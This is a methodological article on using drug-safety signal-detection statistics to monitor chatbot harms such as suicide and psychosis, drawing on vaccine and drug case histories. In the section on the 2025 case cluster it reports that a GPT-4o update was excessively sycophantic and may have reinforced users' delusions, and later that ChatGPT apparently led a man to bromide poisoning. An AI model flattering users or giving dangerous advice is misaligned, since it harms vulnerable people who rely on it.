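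Mengesha and colleagues also calculated how confident they could be in their classification. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, "Mitigating" had a probability of 58.6%. The probability that harm per conversation had risen was 9.8%, and in the remaining 31.6% of simulations the trends were too flat to classify. The factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough guesses, so the 58.6% is itself uncertain.

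Counts of incidents in the news, by contrast, would have suggested no change in the risk per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both suicides, and six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025. That is a threefold increase, the same as the increase in exposure. But with numbers this small, one more lawsuit or one fewer news story could change the trend. The database also includes articles about general patterns. When a language model counted the harms in all the matching entries for 2025, its total was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two such articles.

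Mengesha and colleagues also note that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm that chatbots prevent. Under their assumptions, conversations in which the chatbot responded well rose from 1.6 million in 2024 to 8 million in 2025, growing much faster than the harmful ones. Subtracting one count from the other would not give the net effect on deaths, because most people in both groups would have survived whatever the chatbot wrote.

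## Statistical tests for a signal

Outsiders rarely know how many people use a chatbot, or how many of them would have had a crisis without using it. Disproportionality analysis doesn't require either number, because it compares reports only with other reports. An outcome is disproportionate if it makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

### Disproportionality in a two-by-two table

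Suppose a database holds 3,000 reports about chatbots, and 60 of them describe a suicidal or psychotic crisis:

| | Crisis reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Total | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides product A's share of crisis reports by the share for all other products. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, dividing crisis reports by non-crisis reports in each row:

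PRR = (40 / 1,000) / (20 / 2,000) = 4% / 1% = 4.0

ROR = (40 / 960) / (20 / 1,980) ≈ 4.1

The information component (IC) compares the number of crisis reports with the number we would expect if product A were no different from the rest of the database. Product A has a third of all reports, so we would expect it to have a third of the 60 crisis reports, or 20. *Signals of interstitial lung disease*, a study of cancer drugs, uses this formula:

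IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 20.5) ≈ 0.98

An IC of 0 means the number of reports is as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Product A has a PRR of 4 but only about twice the expected number of crisis reports, because the expected number is based on the whole database, including product A's own crisis reports.

Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts is a simple form of Bayesian shrinkage. It has the same effect as starting with a weak assumption that the product is ordinary and revising it as reports come in. Suppose a new chatbot has one crisis report when we would expect 0.1. The raw ratio is 10, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5 / 0.6, or 2.5. With 100 reports when we would expect 10, the raw ratio is also 10, but the adjusted ratio is 9.6. Shrinkage therefore keeps a single coincidence or hoax from producing a very high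 score, while barely changing a ratio based on many reports. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* gives this as the reason to prefer Bayesian measures when data are sparse.

Drug safety researchers call a result a signal only if it passes certain thresholds. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the most common ones:

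| Measure | Usual threshold | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, and at least 3 reports | 4.0, with a chi-square of 29 and 40 reports |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports | Lower end 2.4, with 40 reports |
| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | Lower end 0.46 |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the shares were equal. Product A passes all three tests easily. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises organisations that want fewer false alarms to require more reports rather than a higher ratio. A real effect may raise the risk only modestly, so a high threshold for the ratio could miss it.

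Running many tests also produces false alarms. Checking 20 outcomes for each of 10 chatbots takes 200 tests. Even if the chatbots are all alike, the lower end of the 95% interval will be above 1 by chance in about 2.5% of these tests, producing about five false signals. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would prevent most of these but would also hide some weaker real effects.

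### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that product A's users are four times as likely to have a crisis. Suppose product A has 100 million users and the other products have 10 million between them. Product A then has 0.4 crisis reports per million users and the others have 2 per million, so its rate of reported crises is a fifth of theirs, even though its PRR is 4. The true rates could compare differently, because the reporting probability may vary between products.

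Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 published disproportionality studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link or misused disproportionality ratios to compare the safety of drugs. In response to such problems, 34 drug safety experts agreed on a 14-item checklist for publishing these analyses, as *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains.

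The ratio can also change because people start writing about something else. Suppose a campaign like #keep4o adds 3,000 posts praising product A to the database, and none of them mentions a crisis. Product A now has 40 crisis reports among 4,000:

PRR = (40 / 4,000) / (20 / 2,000) = 1% / 1% = 1.0

The ROR also falls to 1.0 and the IC to 0, so the signal of harm disappears even though the same 40 people had crises. If several hundred of the new posts credited product A with saving a life, the campaign could also create a signal of benefit. An analyst should therefore calculate the ratio with and without the campaign posts.

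Lawsuits can have the opposite effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for cases of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine that was the subject of mass lawsuits over bone and kidney damage, had an ROR of 157.9 in all reports but only 6.3 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of its 7,027 cases. The ROR was 6.2 in a Canadian database and 10.5 in a Japanese one, where lawyers file far fewer such reports, although the Canadian figure came from only three cases.

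Removing the reports that lawyers filed would not have solved the problem. Across all drugs, 46 of the 47 osteonecrosis signals remained after Qi and colleagues removed those reports, but only 35 remained when they used only reports from health professionals. Law firms also encourage people to report, and those reports can come in through consumers or manufacturers with no sign that a lawyer was involved.

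Reports about chatbots would be harder to separate this way, because few come from clinicians. A database could at least record who wrote each report, what prompted them to write it and whether they were involved in a lawsuit. If a signal appeared only in reports from people who were suing, it would need confirmation from another source.

### Masking and the choice of comparison

A product with a large share of the reports can hide signals, a problem known as masking. ChatGPT accounts for 68.1% of the Human Line Project's reports, so an analyst using the IC would expect 68.1% of the reports of any outcome to involve ChatGPT. Even if all of them did, the observed number would be only about 1.5 times the expected number (1 / 0.681). Drug databases rarely have this problem to the same degree. *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* examined a Chinese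 database in which levofloxacin, a widely used antibiotic, accounted for only 6.18% of reports, so its ratio could have reached 16.

The PRR has no such limit, because it compares ChatGPT only with other products. But the Human Line Project's data would provide just 59 reports for that comparison. Rare outcomes such as suicide might appear once or not at all among them, which would make the ratio very unstable or impossible to calculate.

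A dominant product can also hide a signal for a smaller one. Suppose these are all the reports in a database:

| | Crisis reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant chatbot | 70 | 700 | 10% |
| Smaller chatbot | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| All others | 4 | 200 | 2% |

Compared with everything else in the database, the smaller chatbot has a PRR of only 1.2, because most of the comparison reports come from the dominant chatbot, which has the same problem. Excluding the dominant chatbot's reports raises the smaller chatbot's PRR to 5.

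Qi and colleagues measured how strong masking can be. They chose 34 drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines and blood pressure medicines. Their RORs should have been around 1, but all 34 were below 1, with a median of 0.16. Drugs with huge numbers of osteonecrosis reports had made the other drugs look unusually safe. When the researchers removed the drugs with huge numbers of reports, the remaining estimates rose by a factor of about 2.35.

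A low ratio is therefore not evidence that a product protects people. A companion app with an ROR of 0.2 for suicide reports could be preventing suicides, but the ratio could also be low because lawsuits over ChatGPT added many suicide reports to the database, or because the app's users write mostly about other things, such as billing.

Masking is part of a wider problem of choosing what to compare a chatbot with. The European Medicines Agency's method assumes that the comparison reports cover diverse products, most of which don't cause the event. This may not be true of a database of chatbot reports. If every chatbot reinforces delusions equally often, delusions will make up a similar share of each one's reports, and every PRR will be close to 1. Comparing chatbots with each other can therefore show that one is unusual, but not that they all share a harm or benefit.

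An analyst could look for an effect that chatbots share by comparing them with other software, such as search engines, games and social media. But people write about these products for different reasons, so a difference in the reports might not reflect a difference in effects. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot avoids some of this problem, because the users and reporting channels are more similar, but it would miss any effect that both versions have.

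Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database and then checking whether the result holds with narrower comparisons. They warn that a signal for heart damage from a cancer drug could appear when the drug is compared with all drugs but disappear when it is compared with other cancer drugs, many of which also harm the heart. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* describes a similar check on methylphenidate, which made up 51.3% of the comparison pool. The researchers also compared it with all medicines that children take and still found no strong signal, which suggests that the drug's large share of the original pool was not hiding one.

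### Observed-to-expected tests and repeated checks

An observed-to-expected test compares the number of events with a background rate instead of with reports about other products. It works best for a service that knows who its users are and can find out what happened to them. Suppose a health service offers a chatbot to 200,000 people, and the suicide rate among similar people is 10 per 100,000 a year. We would expect 20 deaths a year, or 5 in three months. If 12 people die in the first three months, the ratio is

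observed / expected = 12 / 5 = 2.4

If the deaths are independent and the chatbot has no effect, the chance of 12 or more deaths is about 0.5%. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.2 to 4.2. This result would justify an urgent investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the extra deaths. People who chose to use it may have been in more danger than the people used to calculate the background rate.

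Incomplete records can hide an excess of deaths but can't create one. If the service had learned of only half the deaths, the true number would be about 24, and the excess would be even larger. A claim of benefit is more fragile because missing records can look like lives saved. If the service expected five deaths but knew of only two, the chatbot might have saved three people, or the service might not have heard about three deaths. Even with complete records, there would be a 12% chance of two or fewer deaths if the chatbot had no effect.

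The health service would probably not wait three months before looking at the data. But if it checks the accumulating data repeatedly at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten. Sequential tests keep this chance under control. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the data so far, for example that the death rate is normal or that it has doubled:

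likelihood ratio = 2^observed × e^(−expected)

Each death doubles the ratio, and each death that we would normally expect divides it by about 2.7. The service raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 16. If it falls to 0.21, the service stops and concludes that a doubling is unlikely. These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, however often the service checks. They correspond to these numbers of deaths:

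| Expected deaths so far | Raise an alarm at | Conclude that a doubling is unlikely at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 10 | 19 or more | 12 or fewer |
| 15 | 26 or more | 19 or fewer |
| 20 | 33 or more | 26 or fewer |

With 26 deaths when 20 were expected, a doubling is unlikely, but a 30% increase would fit the data very well, so the last column doesn't mean that the chatbot is safe. Someone worried about an increase smaller than a doubling would have to design the test to detect it from the start and wait longer for an answer.

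Sequential tests also depend on events being recorded promptly. A monitor that counted only deaths with a known link to a chatbot would have missed Sophie Rottenberg's death for five months, until her family found her conversations. Such delays make the latest counts too low.

A developer could get faster results by checking a proxy outcome every day after an update, such as the share of conversations that a classifier flags for signs of delusion. The expected share would come from the previous version. The developer would have to use the same classifier throughout the comparison, because a new one could raise or lower the share by itself.

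The choice of test depends mainly on what data someone has:

| Test | Data needed | Best use for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality | Reports on several products, collected in the same way and covering many outcomes | Finding a chatbot with an unusual pattern of reports when nobody knows the number of users |
| Observed-to-expected | A nearly complete count of events, the number of users and time they were followed, and a background rate from similar people | A health service, university or employer that can follow its users |
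| Sequential test | The same data, arriving quickly, with limits set in advance | Monitoring a trial or a proxy outcome after an update |

The usefulness of reports also depends on the outcome. Cutroneo and colleagues consider reports most useful for events that are rare overall but often caused by drugs, such as a particular disturbance of the heart rhythm. They recommend health records for events that are common regardless of drug use, such as heart attacks. Suicide and psychosis are more like heart attacks because they have many causes. Reports are better suited to events that would hardly ever happen without a chatbot, such as a delusion built around a phrase the chatbot invented.

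### A cluster of cases in 2025

Events that cluster in time can also be a signal. Of the 185 Human Line Project reports, 86 gave the month and year the harm began, and most of these fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that its GPT-4o update was excessively sycophantic, or flattering. That month, the company also introduced memory that carried over between conversations. Either change could plausibly make a chatbot more likely to reinforce a delusion.

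But the number of users was also growing, and by August "AI psychosis" was in the news. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, so it is a poor explanation for cases that began in August or September. GPT-4o may have remained too agreeable even without the update, but that would not explain why cases increased in April.

The timing of the survey could have created the cluster by itself. The form collected responses from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, and the median length of symptoms was four months. If people typically wrote in about four months after the harm began, their reports would mostly describe harm that began between April and October 2025, whatever OpenAI had done. This check is rough, because the length of symptoms isn't the same as the delay before reporting, but it makes the cluster weak evidence that either change to ChatGPT caused the harm.

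The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | A sudden rise among GPT-4o users in late April and a fall after the withdrawal, with no such change for other chatbots |
| Memory | A lasting rise among people with memory switched on, compared with similar people who had it off |
| Growing use | More cases, but no change in the number per user |
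| Press attention | More reports after news stories, including reports of older cases, but no matching rise in hospital admissions |
| Timing of the survey | A later cluster among people who respond later |

The survey's timing is the easiest explanation to test. If the Human Line Project keeps its form open, and reports from late 2026 mostly describe harm that began in mid-2026, the original cluster in mid-2025 was probably an artefact of when the survey ran. If later reports still mostly describe harm that began in mid-2025, something probably did happen then.

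Testing the other explanations requires data that the reports don't contain. Monthly user numbers would let researchers calculate cases per user. OpenAI could also provide the dates when each account received the update and the memory feature. If memory contributed to the increase, cases should have risen later among users who received it later. Hospital records would help separate a rise in illness from a rise in reporting, because doctors record admissions whether or not a relative has read about "AI psychosis".

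Comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots would help too, but 86 dated cases are too few for a clear answer. For example, if ChatGPT cases rose from 10 before April to 40 afterwards, while cases for other chatbots rose from 5 to 8, ChatGPT's increase would be 2.5 times as large (4 / 1.6). But the 95% interval would run from 0.7 to 9.3, so even a difference that large could be due to chance.

Choosing an explanation after seeing the dates makes a coincidental match more likely. Developers change their chatbots so often that almost any peak in cases will fall near an update. If a developer makes one notable change a month, every date is within about two weeks of a change. For a fair test, researchers should name the update and the delay they expect before they look at when the cases began.

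### How well social media worked for drugs

Drug researchers have already tried to find rare harms by searching millions of public posts. The most cited test is probably from WEB-RADR, a European project. For *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues collected Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. They used software to identify the drugs and possible side effects, applied measures such as the PRR and IC, and then ran the same tests on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of drug reports.

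One reference list contained 200 confirmed safety signals, and another contained 62 changes to drug labels by the FDA. The researchers counted how many each source would have flagged before a reference date:

| | Twitter and Facebook, at best | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed signals | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| FDA label changes | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

Even the 31 early detections are weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that raises enough alarms will sometimes be right. The researchers also measured how well each source separated real signals from false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the list of 200 signals, Twitter and Facebook scored between 0.47 and 0.53, and VigiBase scored between 0.64 and 0.69. The researchers concluded that this kind of broad search "performs poorly" and should not take resources from other safety work.

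VigiBase also missed two thirds of the signals, but statistical screening of formal reports can still add to other monitoring. PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring* describes a study of the European Union's database in which screening could have found about 54% of the safety issues earlier than routine methods did.

Later reviews were more positive about social media. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found 60 studies that compared social media with another source. Researchers in 47 of them supported using social media as a supplement, and nine studies found that it revealed some side effects earlier. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box* reviewed 14 studies, most of which found useful signals three months to nine years before regulators acted. Most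 of the successful studies used specialised health forums, where more posts describe patients' own experiences.

These results are weaker than they sound. Golder and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the 60 studies. Only 13 of the studies tried to separate personal experiences from other mentions of a side effect, and only six mentioned trying to remove bots or spam. Studying drugs already known to be dangerous also makes detection seem easier than it is, because a researcher who knows which side effect to look for doesn't have to investigate all the false alarms that a monitor would have faced at the time.

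Many of the studies found no serious side effects on social media. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared posts on a drug review site with reports to the FDA. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, serious cases made up 2.5% of the reviews and 38.2% of the FDA reports. This scarcity of serious cases is a particular problem for anyone looking for deaths or psychosis, which the people affected may be even less likely to post about than pain.

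WEB-RADR's software was also basic, mainly searching for words from a list, but patients often describe symptoms in everyday language. Golder and colleagues believe this seriously undermined the project's conclusion. They point to a later system that scored 0.944 out of 1 on a combined measure of what share of side effects it found and what share of its detections were correct. "ChatGPT saved my life" might refer to a suicide attempt or a late essay, and searching for listed words can't distinguish the two. Large language models should be better still at understanding such context.

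There is less evidence that these models work well outside the data their creators tested them on. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, by Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, covers 33 papers on using language models to detect side effects after a drug goes on sale. Some models performed very well, but few had been externally validated. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false detections when the event is rare. If 1 in 100,000 posts describes an averted suicide and a model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, there will be about 100 false detections for each post that does describe one.

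An AI developer can infer that forums are worth reading for unfamiliar effects, especially mild ones, and that a few detailed posts may be more useful than a count of millions of posts. A lack of posts about deaths shouldn't reassure anyone. A better language model can find more of the relevant posts, but it can't recover events that nobody wrote about or correct for a campaign that encouraged thousands of people to post.

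A developer could also test its monitoring software as WEB-RADR did. It could take problems it has already confirmed, such as the sycophantic update, and run the software on posts from before it recognised them. The results should include how many problems the software found in time and how many false alarms staff would have had to investigate. The European Medicines Agency recommends testing a detection system on the database where it will be used, because performance varies between databases. Software that works on posts about medicines may therefore do much worse on posts about chatbots.

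## When reports proved right and wrong about medicines

Spontaneous reports have revealed some dangerous side effects within weeks, but have also suggested others that large studies did not confirm. Studies confirmed that the RotaShield vaccine caused bowel obstruction in infants and that Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare kind of blood clot. Reports also raised concerns about suicidal behaviour in people taking the stop-smoking drug varenicline or GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, but large studies found little or no added risk.

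### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine to protect infants against rotavirus, in August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea. The vaccine's suspected side effect was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. In 27 trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

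By 7 July 1999, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) had received 15 reports of it in vaccinated infants, and scans had confirmed every one. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the reports with chance. New York hospitals had recorded 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year before the vaccine existed, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. In the week after a dose, coincidence alone would therefore produce

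1.5 million × 51 per 100,000 a year × 7/365 of a year ≈ 15 cases

The first dose of the rotavirus vaccine raised infants' risk of intussusception more than twentyfold in the week after vaccination. VAERS had only 11 reports of cases in that week, which, taken at face value, meant that the risk was slightly lower than usual. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) puts the true effect at about one extra case per 10,000 doses, so 1.5 million doses would have caused roughly 150 cases, of which at most a tenth had been reported to VAERS.

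In the previous eight years, VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine. The pattern of the new reports was more alarming than their number. Thirteen of the 15 infants had fallen ill after the first of the three doses, and 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose, all between the third and seventh days. If those 12 cases had been scattered at random over the week, the chance of none falling on the first two days would have been (5/7)^12, or about 2%. That figure overstates the evidence, because those days were picked out after seeing the data. But parents' readiness to blame a recent injection can't explain the gap, because it would have produced reports from the first two days as well.

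Early data from two studies put the rate of intussusception in the week after vaccination at 314 per 100,000 infants a year in a Californian health plan and 292 in Minnesota, both about six times the background rate. The Californian figure was based on a single case, so the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.7 to 50. On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine despite this uncertainty. The delay carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

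The study that settled the question had begun in May, after only nine reports. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age. Of the sick infants, 17.2% had received RotaShield, against 12.8% of the healthy ones, a crude odds ratio of 1.4. For the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7. Without vaccination dates, this very strong effect would have looked weak. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, ten months after the first report.

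Publicity was mostly useful here because it uncovered real cases that nobody had reported. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August, up from 15 in early July. Medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of the 112 as bowel obstructions.

### The Janssen vaccine and rare clots

US regulators authorised Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. They recommended pausing its use 45 days later, after six reports, each of a patient with both a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by then, according to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*.

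Six cases among millions of people may sound like a coincidence, but the combination hardly ever occurs. Hovi, Palmu and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, searched hospital records for all 5.5 million people in Finland and found 0.18 cases per million people every 28 days. Their study came too late to help with the decision, but it allows a check:

6.8 million × 0.18 per million ≈ 1.2 cases

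If 1.2 cases were expected by chance, the probability of six or more would be about 0.2%. The true expected number was lower because many people had received their dose less than 28 days earlier.

Counting only clots with low platelets made the signal detectable, because it excluded most of the coincidental cases and kept those the vaccine may have caused. When Hovi and colleagues counted all brain clots of this kind, whatever the platelet count, the background rate was 1.28 per million, seven times the rate for clots with low platelets. At that rate, chance would have produced about nine clots after 6.8 million doses, and five or six extra ones would have been hard to notice. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which uses similar technology, had the same problem in Europe. The number of unusual clots after it could still have fitted the background rate, but the low platelets were harder to dismiss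 as coincidence.

By 21 April, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases after 7.98 million doses. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) reported in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that symptoms had begun 6 to 15 days after vaccination. Antibodies that cause clots and low platelets provided a biological clue. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, laboratories found them in all 11 patients they tested, none of whom had a record of taking heparin, a blood thinner that occasionally provokes such antibodies. Vaccination resumed on 23 April with a warning.

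By the end of August, the count had reached 54 cases and 8 deaths after 14.1 million doses. *Case Series of Thrombosis With Thrombocytopenia Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) gives a rate of 3.83 cases per million doses, about 450 times the rate of 0.00855 per million for the mRNA vaccines, which had three cases in the same reporting system. Publicity may have made doctors quicker to report a clot after the Janssen vaccine, but even if it made them ten times as likely to report one, the rate would still be 45 times as high.

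The early reports were less reliable about who was at risk. Women aged 18 to 49 accounted for 13 of the first 15 cases but only 26 of the 54 known by August, as Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) noted in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. The first publicised cases of chatbot harm could likewise mislead readers about which users are vulnerable.

No single large study confirmed that the Janssen vaccine caused these clots, as Murphy and colleagues' study had done for RotaShield and its harm. Li, Burn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*, matched about 760,000 people who received the Janssen vaccine with people who received Pfizer's. The rate ratio for venous clots combined with low platelets was 2.26, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 5.52, which is compatible with no effect. At 3.83 cases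 per million, a group of that size would be expected to contain about three cases. Oliver and colleagues instead based their causal conclusion on the unusual features of the illness, its timing and a plausible mechanism. *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) has since identified that mechanism. In people with certain gene variants, a mutation can redirect antibodies from a protein in the vaccine's virus to one that platelets release.

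In December 2021, CDC's vaccine advisers voted unanimously to recommend mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. They still judged the Janssen vaccine better than no vaccine.

### Varenicline and suicidal behaviour

Varenicline, which Pfizer sells as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. In 2009, after reports of suicidal behaviour, hostility and depression among users, the FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. It also ordered the makers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a large trial.

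The reports about varenicline were hard to interpret because people who quit smoking often become agitated or depressed without any drug, and many smokers already have a psychiatric disorder. Later studies of medical records found no increase in risk, but the warning may have distorted their results. Doctors who knew of it may have steered their sicker patients away from varenicline, which would make the drug look safer than it was. Studies of chatbots could be distorted in the same way if families respond to the news by keeping vulnerable relatives from using them.

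When Pfizer asked the FDA in 2014 to remove the warning, the agency's advisers voted to wait for the trial, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*. Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues (2016) published it as *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers*, but most people call it EAGLES. The researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for another 12. About half had a psychiatric disorder. The main outcome combined moderate and severe psychiatric events of many kinds:

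| Smokers | Varenicline | Placebo | Difference (95% interval), percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.4% | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) |
| Psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 4.9% | +1.59 (−0.42 to +3.59) |

The placebo column shows why there could be so many sincere reports. Among a million smokers with a psychiatric disorder, about 49,000 would have a moderate or severe event while trying to quit on a placebo. If they had been taking varenicline instead, many of them or their doctors could reasonably have blamed the drug.

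Anthenelli and colleagues concluded that varenicline and bupropion were highly unlikely to cause such events in more than 1.5% of smokers without a psychiatric disorder, or more than 4% of those with one. These limits are useful for a broad group of symptoms but are very weak evidence about suicide. At the average US rate of about 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 0.14 suicides in 24 weeks among the 2,016 people who took varenicline. Even if the drug had multiplied the risk by ten, there would have been a 25% chance of no suicides. The trial also excluded anyone the investigators judged to be at high risk of suicidal behaviour.

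In September 2016, 10 of 19 advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, and the FDA removed it in December. European regulators had already dropped their own warning, according to *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban* (Perrone, 2016). The FDA said the risk was lower than it had suspected but "still present", especially in people with a history of mental illness, and it kept a less prominent warning on the label (FDA, 2016).

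The years of caution may also have led to deaths. Anthenelli and colleagues point out that fear of side effects had made some doctors and smokers reluctant to use varenicline. Between weeks 9 and 24 of the trial, 25% of smokers without a psychiatric disorder stayed off cigarettes with varenicline, compared with 11% on placebo.

### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency began reviewing about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm among people taking liraglutide or semaglutide, two GLP-1 drugs. The agency put their total use at more than 20 million patient-years. If 5% of users had serious thoughts of suicide each year, as American adults do, there would be a million cases even if the drugs had no effect. At the world's average suicide rate, about 1,800 users would have killed themselves. The 150 reports were therefore no sign of an excess, but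 they could not rule one out because nobody knew what share of cases had been reported.

Health records provided a better comparison. A January 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* of about 240,000 American patients compared people starting semaglutide for obesity with people starting other weight-loss drugs. Over six months, 0.11% of the semaglutide group had a first record of suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.43% of the other group. This doesn't show that semaglutide prevents suicidal thoughts, because the comparison drugs included bupropion, which is also an antidepressant. Doctors may have preferred it for patients with symptoms of depression that the records didn't fully capture.

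The European Medicines Agency concluded in April 2024 that the evidence did not support a causal link. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the weight-loss versions of these drugs. It had pooled placebo-controlled trials with more than 100,000 patients and found no increase in risk.

### When a few reports are enough

CDC says the available monitoring succeeded with RotaShield because the event was unusual, occurred soon after vaccination, and happened often enough to be detected. Effects that appear gradually or after a long delay are harder to catch, as are rarer ones, such as the paralysis that the oral polio vaccine caused about once in a million doses.

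A background rate near zero also helps, but RotaShield shows that it isn't essential. Intussusception affects about 1 infant in 2,000 to 3,000 in the first year of life. What matters is how many cases chance would produce in the period when the product could have caused them. The share of cases that the product caused is

share caused = caused cases / (caused cases + coincidental cases)

| Product and outcome | Caused | Coincidental | Share caused |
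|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield: bowel obstruction within a week | 10 per 100,000 doses | 1 per 100,000 doses | 91% |
| Janssen: clots with low platelets within four weeks | 3.65 per million doses | 0.18 per million doses | 95% |
| Varenicline: psychiatric events in smokers with a disorder | 1.6 per 100 people, but possibly none | 4.9 per 100 people | 25%, but possibly none |
| A chatbot that raises suicide risk by 1%: suicides in a year | 0.09 per 100,000 users | 9 per 100,000 users | 1% |

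The figures are approximate. The RotaShield row averages over all three doses, and the Finnish background rate in the Janssen row covers only brain clots. But the gap between the vaccines and the chatbot is very large. A doctor treating an infant for bowel obstruction five days after a first dose of RotaShield could be fairly confident that the vaccine was responsible, whereas a coroner who knew only that someone had used a chatbot before dying by suicide would have almost no reason to think the chatbot had caused the death, even if it did raise the risk by 1%.

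Knowing how many people were exposed also matters. Regulators could estimate how many doses of each vaccine people had received and when each dose was given. AI developers know how many accounts they have, but a user count doesn't distinguish people who asked for one recipe from people who talked to the chatbot all night.

Suicide and psychosis therefore lack most of the features that made the vaccine reports informative. Their background rates are high, and they don't occur at a predictable interval after a conversation. They resemble the outcomes in the varenicline and GLP-1 reports. A small number of reports would not be reassuring either, since RotaShield had fewer reports than would be expected by chance while it was harming infants.

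### AI effects that reports could reveal

A single report is most likely to be strong evidence when the injury matches something specific and unusual that a chatbot wrote. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later, he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago but is now very rare. His case would have been strong evidence with the conversation, but the doctors could not obtain it, so they couldn't confirm what ChatGPT had told him.

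A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same false instruction to take a toxic substance, and poisoning with that substance normally affects one person in a million each year. Over the next three months, the number of coincidental poisonings among those 10,000 people would be

10,000 × 1 per million a year × 1/4 of a year = 0.0025

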